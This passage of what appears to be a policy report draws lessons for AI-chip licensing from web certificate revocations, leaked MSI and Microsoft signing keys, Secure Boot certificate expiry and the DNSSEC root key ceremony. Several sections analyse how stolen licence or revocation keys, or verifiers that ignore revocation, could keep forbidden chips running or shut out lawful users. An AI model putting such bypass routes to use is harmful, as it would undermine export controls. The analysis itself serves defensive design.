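Certificate authorities have to obey the laws of the countries they operate in, and several acted against Russia. Böck reports in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* that DigiCert and Sectigo revoked the certificates of Russian organisations or refused to issue new ones. In March 2022 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development launched its own authority. Since the major browsers did not trust it, the government told people to install the authority's root certificate themselves or use a Russian browser, Yandex or Atom.

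Many banks moved instead to GlobalSign, a Japanese certificate authority, and stayed there for four years, according to Mediazona's *HTTPState. Seven Russian banks have moved to a certificate authority* (2026). In June 2026, GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned companies. In *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026), the internet data company IPinfo attributes the change to new rules from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards. IPinfo says the rules require authorities to follow sanctions restrictions.

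Antipov's *Санкции догнали российский бизнес за рубежом. Иностранные центры отозвали 220 SSL-сертификатов* (2026) reports that foreign certificate authorities had revoked about 11,300 Russian certificates by 18 November. The revocations affected about 1,300 organisations, including six banks that together lost about 2,100 certificates. HARICA, a Greek academic authority, revoked 1,577 certificates in one second on 25 July, according to ComNews' *Сертификаты под нож. Иностранные удостоверяющие центры отозвали SSL-сертификаты российских компаний* (2026).

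Sanctions may not explain all of these revocations. The banks had moved to HARICA after losing their GlobalSign certificates, and HARICA at first refused to revoke the new ones, saying that its certificates identified only a domain and that it was not the "competent authority" to make legal judgements about the owners. But in March HARICA had also stopped including the address for live status queries in its certificates and forgotten to say in its published policy that the address was now optional (HARICA, 2026). The certificates therefore broke the policy, and industry rules required HARICA to revoke all those issued from then until it corrected the problem on 20 July. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told users of a certificate service for universities that theirs would be revoked on 25 July, the day of the largest wave of Russian revocations.

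That wave included 1,614 of the 3,456 Russian certificates that HARICA revoked. HARICA may have revoked some or all of those 1,614 because of the paperwork error, although a sanctioned bank would probably have had more trouble than a Czech university getting a replacement. The episode also shows that strict rules can cause a mass revocation even when nobody has stolen a key or broken a law. A chip authority with equally strict rules could stop thousands of machines because of a mistake in its own documents.

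The banks then switched to TrustAsia, a Chinese authority, and in early August seven of them began using certificates from the Russian state. They had gone through three foreign authorities in under two months. On 20 November the Italian authority Actalis revoked certificates for almost 20 domains of Sber's Belarusian bank. Antipov reports that a replacement from the South Korean authority NAVER, valid from the same day, was soon revoked too.

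Antipov also gives the official reasons for 220 revocations affecting Russian companies' sites in neighbouring countries. The certificate authorities recorded 142 as a withdrawal of privileges, 77 as replacements, one as the owner ceasing to operate and none as the result of a stolen key. In this group, the authorities used revocation, which was designed largely for security emergencies, mainly to stop serving customers they no longer wanted.

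Companies not on the sanctions lists were also at risk. The Russian domain registrar RU-CENTER, cited by ComNews, says a third party's complaint can be enough to start a review. RU-CENTER helps customers obtain Russian certificates, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but HARICA's error suggests the general point is correct.

### How far the Russian substitute spread

For its first four years, hardly any websites used the state authority. In June 2026, IPinfo examined about 165,000 .ru domains with valid certificates and found 17 that used it, or about one in 10,000. Let's Encrypt, a US non-profit that issues free certificates, covered about 74%, and GlobalSign covered 13.4%. IPinfo may have missed some sites if its software treated state certificates as invalid, but it seems unlikely to have missed enough to change the finding that very few sites used them.

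Acceptance of the certificates spread much further than their use. *Beyond OS Trust Stores* (Tolley, Morse and Crandall, 2026) examined 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store, and found that 399 (28.6%) contained the state's root certificate or the one directly below it. Among the 100 most popular apps, those containing the certificates accounted for 81.4% of downloads. The files often had the same names and locations in unrelated apps, so many developers had probably received them in shared software components. The study did not test whether each app used the certificates when it ran, and some copies may be leftovers. Even so, much of the preparation for switching to the state's certificates was done before most companies needed to switch.

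The revocations of 2026 then pushed some large organisations to switch to state certificates, though often only in part. T-Bank, for example, moved its older address, tinkoff.ru, to a state certificate but kept its main one on Let's Encrypt. *The russians will burn through millions of rubles*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, says that 90% of the Russian market still relies on foreign certificates. The service is not a neutral source, since Ukraine is at war with Russia, but its figure fits IPinfo's earlier count.

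The main obstacle is getting visitors' browsers to accept the national authority's certificates. In July, people using Chrome, Safari and Edge could not open some Russian sites, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026), and the ministry again urged them to install its root certificate. Draft rules described by Antipov (2026) in *Интернет по паспорту. В России создают государственную систему цифрового доверия* would require state bodies to use the national certificates, possibly from March 2027, while companies could choose whether to use them. CNews' *ФСБ создаст реестр браузеров, обязанных устанавливать российские сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reports that the FSB, Russia's security service, will keep a register of browsers that must include the certificates.

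Once a Russian user installs the root certificate, the state could issue a certificate for Gmail or a foreign news site, and any browser that trusts the root would accept it without a warning. Mediazona points out that the state also has filtering equipment inside Russian internet providers' networks, so it could put itself between a user and the real site, as the attackers did in Iran. EFF raised the same objection in 2022 but conceded that Russians might need the certificates to reach government services. None of these sources shows that Russia has intercepted traffic this way.

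Browser makers can prevent such interception in their own browsers. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state root certificate, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it even on devices whose owners had installed it. If they did the same to Russia's root, they would protect Russians from surveillance but also cut them off from any bank or government site that had no other certificate.

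### Why browsers stopped asking about revocation

While governments and companies found new uses for revocation, the engineers who run the web relied on it less. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the standard live check for revoked certificates, had three serious problems.

Browsers usually failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate when they couldn't check whether it had been revoked. This kept a slow or broken status server from blocking every site that depended on it. But an attacker who can redirect someone to a false site can usually block the status query too, so the check failed against the attackers it most needed to stop, though it still worked against ordinary mistakes.

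Engineers tried to fix this with an option called Must-Staple. The website fetches a recent signed answer from the authority and attaches it to its certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if the answer is missing. Only a very small percentage of Let's Encrypt's customers asked for this option, according to the organisation's timetable for ending the service.

The second problem was privacy, which Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives as the main reason for closing the service. From each query, the authority could see which website somebody was visiting and from which internet address. DigiNotar's logs had helped investigators find victims in Iran, but the same kind of log could help a government find the readers of a banned newspaper. Let's Encrypt did not deliberately keep this information, but warned that a government could legally compel authorities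 to collect it. Live checks on AI chips would create a similar record of when and where companies use their hardware, and Nvidia's service can already create one.

The third problem was the load on the servers. At its peak the service received 340 billion queries a month, or about 130,000 a second, according to daily.dev's *OCSP service has reached end of life*. That is more than ten times the rate at which an authority would need to sign one-day licences for a million of Petrie's chips with 1,000 blocks each. But each request would take the chip authority more work, because every Petrie licence needs its own signature, while a status server can sign one answer and send it to thousands of visitors.

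In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make status servers optional. Let's Encrypt switched its own off on 6 August 2025 and now reports revocations only by publishing lists of revoked certificates. Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025) set 1 May 2026 as the end date for Google's service, after some users asked for more time.

Browsers can download these lists in advance, which avoids revealing individual visits and leaves no live query for an attacker to block. Firefox keeps a compressed copy on the user's computer. Mozilla (2026) told the Forum in March that it wanted more accurate reasons for revocation so that browsers could enforce it more reliably. Browsers still use revocation, but their makers no longer want to depend on it alone.

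### Certificates that last 47 days

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when a browser misses a revocation, because a thief with a website's private key can impersonate the site only until the certificate expires. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025) agreed to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47, the final limit Apple had proposed. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) records 25 of the 30 voting certificate issuers in favour and none against.

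| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Minimum renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | About 1 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | About 2 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | Nearly 4 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | Nearly 8 |

In December 2026 the 200-day limit applies to new certificates. Some older ones will remain valid until mid-April 2027, because the Forum did not shorten the validity of certificates already in use. Suppliers are moving slightly ahead of the deadlines. DigiCert will reduce its maximum to 99 days on 1 March 2027, and Let's Encrypt planned to introduce 45-day certificates from May 2026, according to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*.

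Frequent renewal is practical only if it is automated. Davidson (2025) calls automation essential in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, and Let's Encrypt's customers already use software that requests and installs new certificates automatically. The Forum also left three years between the first reduction in certificate lifetimes and the last. A chip authority could copy this approach by starting with long licences and shortening them once owners could renew reliably. It would still have to choose between fast revocation and protection from outages, but it would have evidence about how often renewals failed before it made a failure more disruptive.

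Expiry lets certificate authorities drop a customer less visibly. With 47-day certificates, an authority could cut off a Russian bank's site within seven weeks by declining to renew its certificate, which would not appear on any revocation list. The Forum is also reducing how long an authority can rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. Authorities will therefore have many more occasions to refuse service, and outsiders may find refusals harder to count than revocations.

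Short lifetimes would have done little against the DigiNotar attack. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have lasted until 26 August, days before the attack became public, and the intruders could have issued another while they controlled the servers. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen website key, but when the authority itself is compromised, browsers have to stop trusting it.

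### Replacing an authority in a browser and in a chip

Russia could create a substitute because a browser's list of trusted authorities is software. A user can add a root certificate in minutes, and an app developer can include one in the next update. Petrie's hardwired chips don't allow a new authority to be added this way. A sanctioned country could set up its own licensing authority, but the chips would reject its licences unless the country also broke the hardware or the original authority's signature scheme.

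A country would have more freedom to ignore a revocation if the check happens outside the chip, as in Nvidia's attestation service. A revoked GPU can still sign a correct report, so a domestic cloud company could write a verifier that ignored Nvidia's revocations. Local customers could then keep using the GPU for confidential work, but foreign developers would still use their own verifiers and withhold their models. This would resemble Russia's state certificates, which work in Yandex's browser but not in Chrome.

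The owner of a chip hardwired to accept one key would also have no other authority to turn to if refused a license. When GlobalSign dropped the Russian banks, they could try Greek and Chinese authorities, and HARICA could question whether it was entitled to judge its customers. Designers could let several authorities license the same chip, but the most lenient one could then license chips that the others had refused, just as a website needs a certificate from only one trusted authority.

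The same permanence would make it hard to recover from a break-in like DigiNotar's. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists with an update, and its customers could buy certificates elsewhere. Chips with replaceable keys could recover in a similar way, but only if their owners could not install keys of their own. Such chips would therefore have to accept only key changes signed by the manufacturer, which would make the manufacturer's signing key a target for theft.

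## Leaked and ageing signing keys at MSI and Microsoft

In spring 2023, intruders published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese company that makes gaming computers and motherboards, including private keys for signing firmware. Binarly, a firmware security company, reported in *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) that the leak included keys for signing complete firmware images for 57 products and keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on firmware at start-up, for 166 products. An earlier count in Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* put the Boot Guard figure at 116.

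Boot Guard works much like Caliptra's start-up check. The manufacturer burns the fingerprint of its root public key into fuses in the chipset, the circuits that connect the processor to the rest of the computer. The matching private key signs the key manifest, a short file containing the fingerprint of a second public key. The second key's private half signs the boot policy, which contains the fingerprint of the first block of firmware. When the computer starts, it checks each signature and fingerprint in turn.

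The MSI files contained the private keys for both the manifest and the policy. Anyone with copies could sign altered firmware that affected computers would accept as genuine, so Binarly considered Boot Guard completely ineffective on those machines.

MSI could not solve this by choosing a new root key, because nobody can reset the blown fuses to overwrite the old key's fingerprint. Blowing more fuses would at best turn the fingerprint into a number that matches no key, and the computer would reject MSI's own firmware too. If only the boot policy key had leaked, MSI could have signed a new manifest that pointed to a replacement key, although the computers would also have needed a way to refuse the old manifest. Binarly says that revoking such keys can take years or be impossible by design, depending on the product.

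Binarly compared the firmware images on MSI's website and found no malicious code in them. However, the leak gave attackers an opportunity that will last as long as the computers do.

The damage may extend beyond one manufacturer. Binarly found another leaked key, which unlocks debugging functions, on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies, though the key may be left over from pre-production versions. It also found Intel and Supermicro devices that used a Boot Guard key from an earlier leak at a Lenovo supplier, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers. In ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023), Intel says that each computer manufacturer generates its own. If Binarly is right, some manufacturers were sharing a key without realising it. Petrie's plan would give each batch of chips a different key to limit the damage from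 a theft, but it would fail in the same way if nobody checked that the factories used different keys.

Part of the problem was how manufacturers stored the keys. Most tools for creating signing keys for Boot Guard and similar technologies read the private key from an ordinary file, according to Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images*. An intruder who copies a company's files therefore also gets the key. A hardware security module would have made copying much harder but would not have helped the owners once a key was public.

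### Spare keys and one-way fuses

Newer designs such as Caliptra include spare keys, and a fuse to revoke each key if it leaks. MSI could have recovered if its computers had worked this way and only the key in use had leaked. Caliptra's fuses store a 384-bit fingerprint of the list of the manufacturer's public keys, which takes up the same fuse space however long the list is.

CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra design stores three copies of each revocation bit. The chip treats a key as revoked if any copy is blown, so a stolen key can still be revoked if one fuse fails to blow. A Caliptra chip can also have several slots for key fingerprints, and the revocation bits apply to whichever slot is in use.

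OpenTitan, an open root-of-trust design coordinated by the non-profit lowRISC, also records the status of its firmware-signing keys in write-once memory. After the chip marks a key as invalid there, no later software can restore it.

The number of replacements depends on how much the designer set aside before the chip left the factory. Commercial chips vary widely:

| Chip | Keys available | Keys that owners can retire |
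|---|---|---|
| AMD Versal, primary keys | 3 | 2, after which another revocation stops the chip from starting |
| AMD Versal, secondary keys | 256 | 255 |
| Digi's embedded boards | 4 | 3, because nobody can revoke the last key |

AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes the two levels in the Versal, a programmable processor. If the manufacturer uses a primary key only to approve secondary keys, it can keep the primary key locked away and use the secondary keys for everyday signing. Over a five-year life, 255 retirements would allow about one a week, compared with one every two and a half years if only two were possible. The two-level arrangement also suits licence keys, since an authority has to use them constantly.

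All three primary keys on an AMD Versal chip can be revoked, which permanently disables the chip. The last key on a Digi board can't be revoked, even if it has been stolen. For an AI chip under export controls, AMD's approach protects the restriction at the risk of leaving the owner with a chip that no longer works, which Digi's approach avoids.

Post-quantum signatures need more storage because their public keys are larger. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* lists one post-quantum public key at 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 bytes for a strong ECDSA key. Caliptra saves most of this space by storing fingerprints instead of whole keys, but the firmware then has to supply the full key each time the chip checks a signature.

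Spare keys do not help if the same attack defeats all of them. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices, accepts three keys, but they must be of the same type and strength, according to Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation*. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 affected that type, a manufacturer would be no safer after replacing the first key with the next. Caliptra's list can combine an elliptic-curve key with a post-quantum one, which gives it a better chance of staying secure if one algorithm is broken.

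The spare private keys also have to be stored where someone who steals the active key can't reach them. The MSI intruders obtained keys for well over a hundred products in one theft, and a manufacturer that kept all four of a chip's keys on one server could lose them all at once. A spare might sit unused for years, so whoever holds it needs a way to detect that it has been stolen.

### A key two years past its retirement date

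Intruders stole a Microsoft key used to sign access tokens, which are short messages that show a mail server that a user has already logged in. Microsoft's own servers, rather than fuses in a chip, controlled which signatures were accepted, so the company could have retired the key at any time. It had planned to do so in March 2021, but the key was still valid in 2023, more than two years later.

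An intruder used the key to sign its own tokens and read other people's email. Microsoft calls the intruder Storm-0558, and investigators linked it to China. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the intruder got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and had access to some of them for at least six weeks. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruder took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

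The stolen key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, should have worked only for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how they checked signatures, some Microsoft services also accepted it for government and business email. Together, the key and the flaw let Storm-0558 open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's online email service. Microsoft thinks the group kept the number of victims low to avoid detection.

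The reason Microsoft was late in retiring the key is probably the most useful detail for anyone designing a chip authority. Microsoft had automated key replacement for business accounts, but staff still replaced the consumer keys by hand, and did so infrequently. In 2021 this manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, so Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about ageing keys still in use.

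A chip authority would face the same temptation to put off changing its licence keys, because a mistake during the change could stop thousands of lawful chips, while a delay has no visible effect. Regular, automated changes would give the operators practice and keep the process from becoming so risky that nobody wants to attempt it.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. It noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert its staff had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual pattern. It relied on a log available only to customers who paid for a premium licence, and few of the other victims had it. Even those with the log seldom examine it in detail because it is so large.

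The forged tokens carried valid signatures, so checking signatures could not expose them. Microsoft first assumed that the intruder had stolen passwords or broken into individual devices, and did not realise until 26 June that somebody was signing tokens with its key. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with the later date. Either way, Microsoft cut off the intruder within about two weeks of the State Department's first suspicion. It also had to clear stored data from other systems, which might otherwise have kept accepting credentials derived from the key.

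Cancelling the key also helped Microsoft trace the intruder's activity. Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, so any new token signed with it had to come from the intruder, Storm-0558, which tried several times to use such tokens and failed.

The review ended in March 2024 without establishing how the intruder got the key. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for this explanation, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft also could not rule out that the intruder had taken other keys. Logs were normally kept for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before 15 May 2023, the start date Microsoft published.

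The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that other cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked. If an authority could not explain how its key was stolen, it would have trouble knowing whether its next key was safe, since the thief might be able to steal that one the same way.

### New certificates for old computers

Microsoft's other large key change was planned years in advance and involved no theft. Before Windows loads, most Windows computers run a check called Secure Boot, which confirms that a trusted party has signed the start-up software. The certificates used for this check were issued in 2011 and expired in 2026. Unlike Boot Guard's fingerprint, they are stored in memory that an update can change.

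According to Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026), the certificate for updating the computer's lists of trusted and revoked signers expired on 24 June. The certificate for start-up software from other companies expired on 27 June, and the one for the boot loader, which starts Windows, expired on 19 October.

The change affected supported versions of Windows released since 2012, on both physical computers and virtual machines. Microsoft describes it in *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) as one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the history of Windows, covering millions of combinations of hardware and firmware. The replacement certificates date from 2023, and almost all computers shipped in 2025 already had them. Most other supported computers received them through ordinary monthly updates.

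Microsoft introduced the certificates in stages, using data from each type of computer to judge whether the update was safe. It updated business computers automatically only if they sent it enough diagnostic information, and organisations had to manage the change themselves on the rest. Operators of secret or isolated AI data centres would probably have to do the same, and a chip authority would find them the hardest to help.

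Some computers could not make the change at all. Only the manufacturer can authorise changes at Secure Boot's deepest level, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that some manufacturers no longer support a given model or cannot supply the firmware it needs. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reports that Microsoft blocked the update on some computers in July because it was failing. Users quoted in Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) said that HP had removed some older models from its list of supported devices because their memory was too small for the new certificates. HP had not responded to their post. Arden White of Microsoft told customers in March that the firmware mattered, not the computer's age.

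Computers that missed the change kept working because the firmware does not reject old signatures when a certificate expires. The expiry mainly limited what Microsoft could sign from then on. Ordinary Windows updates still install, but Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that these computers can no longer receive security fixes for the start-up process or new entries on the list of revoked software. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in a boot loader next year, Microsoft will be able to block it only on computers that received the change.

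The owners can still use Microsoft's procedure to install the new certificates after the old ones expire. But Digital Matters reports that future major versions of Windows will not install on computers without the 2023 certificates.

Missing a certificate change due in 2027 could have more serious consequences. Windows computers use another set of certificates to confirm that they are connected to a genuine Microsoft update server, and these expire on 17 May and 19 June, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) warns in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that computers that miss this change could stop receiving security fixes. They would presumably also lose the easiest way to get the new certificates, since the update service normally delivers them.

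The Secure Boot change went smoothly largely because computers that missed it kept working. But with expiring licences, a chip that missed a change of licence key would stop when its last valid licence ran out. If 1% of a million chips missed the change, 10,000 lawful chips would stop, as many as Petrie's design aims to keep out of an attacker's hands.

Microsoft also had three years in which computers could accept both old and new certificates. An authority can allow such an overlap when a key is only old, and can use the old key to approve the new one. After a theft, forged licences would keep working for as long as the overlap lasted, and the thief could use the old key to approve a key of their own. The authority therefore needs a separate key, kept somewhere else, to approve replacements.

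### Stolen licence keys and stolen revocation keys

The email key gave Storm-0558 access to other people's accounts but no way to lock the owners out. Secure Boot's update key is more powerful. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, its holder can change the lists of both trusted and revoked signers. A thief could therefore approve malicious software or block legitimate software.

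For an AI-chip authority, these powers would have very different consequences. A thief with its licence key can keep forbidden chips running. A thief with its revocation key can shut out lawful users. The designs differ in which of these they expose:

| Design | Keeping forbidden chips in use | Shutting out lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's hardwired blocks | Yes, with the licence key, for as long as the chips last | Not with a copied key, because the chips accept no revocation message |
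| Licences checked by firmware | Yes, with the licence key, until owners install a new one | Possible with the firmware-signing key, if lawful owners install the thief's firmware |
| FlexHEG clusters with central approval | Yes, with the key that signs approvals | Not with a copied key, because approvals simply expire |
| FlexHEG clusters with a table of keys | Yes, with the key that signs the table | Yes, with the same key, by leaving chips out of the table |
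| Nvidia's attestation service | Yes, by certifying fake chips or reporting revoked ones as good | Yes, by reporting good chips as revoked |
| Revocation fuses, as in Caliptra | No, unless the thief also has a firmware-signing key | Yes, and permanently, for anyone able to blow the fuses |

Expiring licences do well in the right-hand column because the authority stops a chip by not renewing its licence. It sends no "off" message that a thief could forge, so an attacker would have to block the authority's servers or destroy its key to shut chips down.

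Petrie's firmware version weakens this protection by requiring each licence to have a higher number than the last. A thief who signed a licence with the highest possible number and got it onto a lawful owner's chip could make that chip refuse every genuine licence afterwards. Chips that rejected large jumps in the numbering would be much harder to disable this way.

Anyone who holds the firmware-signing key can, in principle, do both kinds of harm, but it would be easier to unlock forbidden chips, because their owners would gladly install firmware that ignored licences. A lawful owner has no reason to install a thief's firmware, so the thief would first have to deceive the owner or break into the company's update system.

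Fuses carry the greatest risk of lasting damage from false revocations. Microchip's *Revocation Table* warns that unauthorised changes to a chip's record of revoked keys could invalidate valid keys and stop the chip from starting. Under AMD's rule, three false revocations would make a chip permanently unusable. Digi's rule would keep it running on the last key, which is a good argument for that rule where sabotage is the main fear. False entries in a list or a status server do much less harm, because the authority can correct them and the chip is undamaged.

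The two thefts also differ in how soon anybody would notice. If a thief shut out lawful users, their complaints would reach the authority within hours. A thief who forged licences could stay hidden for years, because the chips check licences offline and the authority never sees them. The State Department found Storm-0558 through unusual activity in its mailboxes, and a chip authority would need similar evidence of use. It could have chips attest which licences they had used, then look for any it had never signed. This would expose the theft only on chips whose owners agreed to the check.

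A state that cannot buy enough AI chips would want to steal the licence key and would have strong reason to use it quietly. A state preparing for a war might prefer the revocation key, which it could save for the right moment and then use to stop an opponent's data centres all at once. An authority can reduce this risk by using separate keys for licensing and revocation, giving them to separate custodians, and requiring several people to approve each use. It can also limit how many chips anyone can revoke in a day, which would slow a thief down without much affecting ordinary enforcement.

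The authority's response to a stolen licence key can still harm lawful users. To stop the forgeries, the authority has to retire the key, and every lawful chip then needs the new key before its current licence expires. DigiNotar's honest customers similarly lost their certificates. Microsoft could retire its email key within days because its own servers checked it. A chip authority would have to reach a million machines in other people's buildings, and the forbidden chips would keep accepting the stolen key unless their owners chose to install the update.

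## Splitting the key: the internet's root key and proposals for AI chips

If one organisation controls a signing key, an intruder can steal it or the organisation can misuse it. The usual remedy is to require a quorum, so that no party can sign alone. The best-known working example protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use.

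DNS originally had no strong protection against forged answers. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures, arranged in a chain like the one for certificates. The root's signatures, at the top, authenticate the keys of endings such as .com and .ru, whose signatures authenticate the keys of the domains below them. A resolver, the server or router that looks up names for its users, stores the root's public key and checks answers against the chain. Anyone who stole the private root key could forge a convincing chain for any name.

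Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, manages the root key and uses it only to sign a short list of keys, including the working keys. Verisign, a US company, holds the working keys and signs the root's entries with them. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who shares control of the root key from sharing control of the working keys. It also lets only the manager of an ending such as .ru request removal of the record linking that ending's keys to the root. The key-holders therefore approve routine technical work and do not vote on whether a country deserves its place on the internet, the kind of decision ICANN refused to make about Russia.

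### Three smartcards out of seven

PTI keeps the root key in HSMs at an eastern and a western site. Using it takes at least seven people in four roles:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers give access to the HSMs and to the deposit boxes that contain the smartcards.
3. Three of seven "crypto officers" unlock their boxes with physical keys and take out their cards.
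4. The officers insert the cards into the HSM one at a time and stay while it is active.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to come from organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. It also publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, so the protection comes from the physical cards, the locks and the other people in the room.

PTI designed these combinations so that, if 5% of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to misuse the key would be below one in a million. Meeting that target depends on the administrator, the witness and the controllers as well as the officers, because the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270.

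The backups have a stricter quorum. PTI encrypts them with a master key and divides that key among seven other outsiders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. The standard method, secret sharing, is easiest to understand when any two of three holders can recover the secret. Whoever splits the secret draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each holder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. A five-of-seven split uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

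PTI, which carries out the internet's central registry work (known as IANA), usually holds four signing ceremonies a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists their dates and agendas. A typical ceremony approves the working keys for three months. No signature from the root key may last more than 21 days, so PTI prepares a series of signatures in advance.

In 2020 the pandemic stopped the key-holders from travelling, so PTI changed its policy on 7 April to let it prepare signatures further ahead. Two ceremonies, on 23 April 2020 and in February 2021, then produced signatures for six quarters. PTI's rules require it to hold the extra signatures until they are close enough to their end dates for normal release.

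For some designs, a chip authority could prepare licences in the same way. It could sign numbered licences for Petrie's firmware version in advance and lock them away, but this would not work for the main version of Petrie's later circuits, because each licence depends on a random number that the chip has not yet generated.

An attacker who could break into one of the root's HSMs would not need the quorum of officers, because each HSM contains the whole key. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 diagram in an archive of US government web pages, shows an alternative in which several organisations would each hold a share of the root key. Today the outsiders hold cards and backup shares, while PTI runs the equipment.

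### The October 2026 replacement

Replacing the root key is slow. An ICANN presentation at NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, describes the delays. The first replacement slipped from 2017 to 2018 because the data didn't make clear whether resolvers were ready. The pandemic prevented the next one, planned for 2021. PTI generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs were nearing the end of their supported life. In April 2024 it generated KSK-2024, the key now in use.

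PTI published KSK-2024 in the root on 11 January 2025. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, resolvers that update automatically should have begun to trust it by 10 February. These resolvers wait until they have seen a new key for 30 days. If a thief used the old key to announce a new one, the delay would give PTI a month to notice and respond. A chip authority could require a similar wait before chips accepted a new licence key.

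The root began using only KSK-2024 on 11 October 2026. Beforehand, ICANN found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it. On 15 October ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major disruption in the first days. It described an administrator whose mail servers, running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, could no longer look up signed domains, so emails went undelivered.

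One of the failures shows how a device can block valid data when it cannot verify the signature. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that a year-old router trusted only the old root key, even with firmware that ASUS had released on 31 August. Reddit's main page loaded, but its images did not, because the router rejected the answers for the image servers. Lookups worked again when Niiranen's queries bypassed the signature check. The owner of a chip that stops without a licence would have no such bypass.

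PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April. The next change will be larger because it involves a new signature scheme. According to Domain Brief, PTI will replace RSA, its current scheme, with ECDSA, introducing a new key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029. Neither scheme is designed to resist quantum computers, so the key-holders will probably have to oversee another change after that.

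### Joint control of AI chips

Proposals for AI would have key-holders make more contentious decisions than the internet's key-holders do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests multisignature control, under which a large training run would need approval from several parties. Petrie and colleagues would let a quorum of states set the rules for FlexHEG devices, and operating licences could require approval from all or most of a set of governments. They think it would be extremely difficult to find one institution that every major power would trust with this authority. Petrie's paper on off-switches proposes a quorum for a narrower reason, to make the licence-signing key harder to steal.

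A chip can check for joint approval in two ways. With a multisignature, each holder has a separate key and the chip counts the valid signatures, so anyone can see who approved. With a threshold signature, the holders have shares of a single key and use them to compute one signature without assembling the key. The chip can check this like an ordinary signature, so it needs no extra circuitry.

Threshold signatures suit hardwired chips better than multisignatures do. When a holder leaves, the holders can issue a new set of shares without changing the public key in the chip. With a multisignature, the chip would need the new holder's public key, which a hardwired circuit can't accept. But if t former holders have kept their old shares, they can still sign together.

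Governments could not consider every licence individually, because one-day licences for a million of Petrie's chips would need thousands of signatures a second. The root's key-holders meet four times a year. A chip authority could use two levels of keys, as the root does. Governments would jointly approve a working key every few weeks, and a server would use it to sign licences automatically.

This would make the quorum practical but weaken it, because a thief who stole the working key could forge licences until the governments' approval of it expired. The chip would have to check the approval as well as the licence, and know when the approval had expired. Petrie's blocks count operations but do not track the date, so they would need another way to recognise a working key whose approval had expired.

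Joint control also has to cover firmware. If three governments must sign a licence but one company can change the firmware that checks it, that company can remove the requirement. A state that joined such a scheme would want the same quorum, or a stricter one, for firmware updates.

### A vote before the signature

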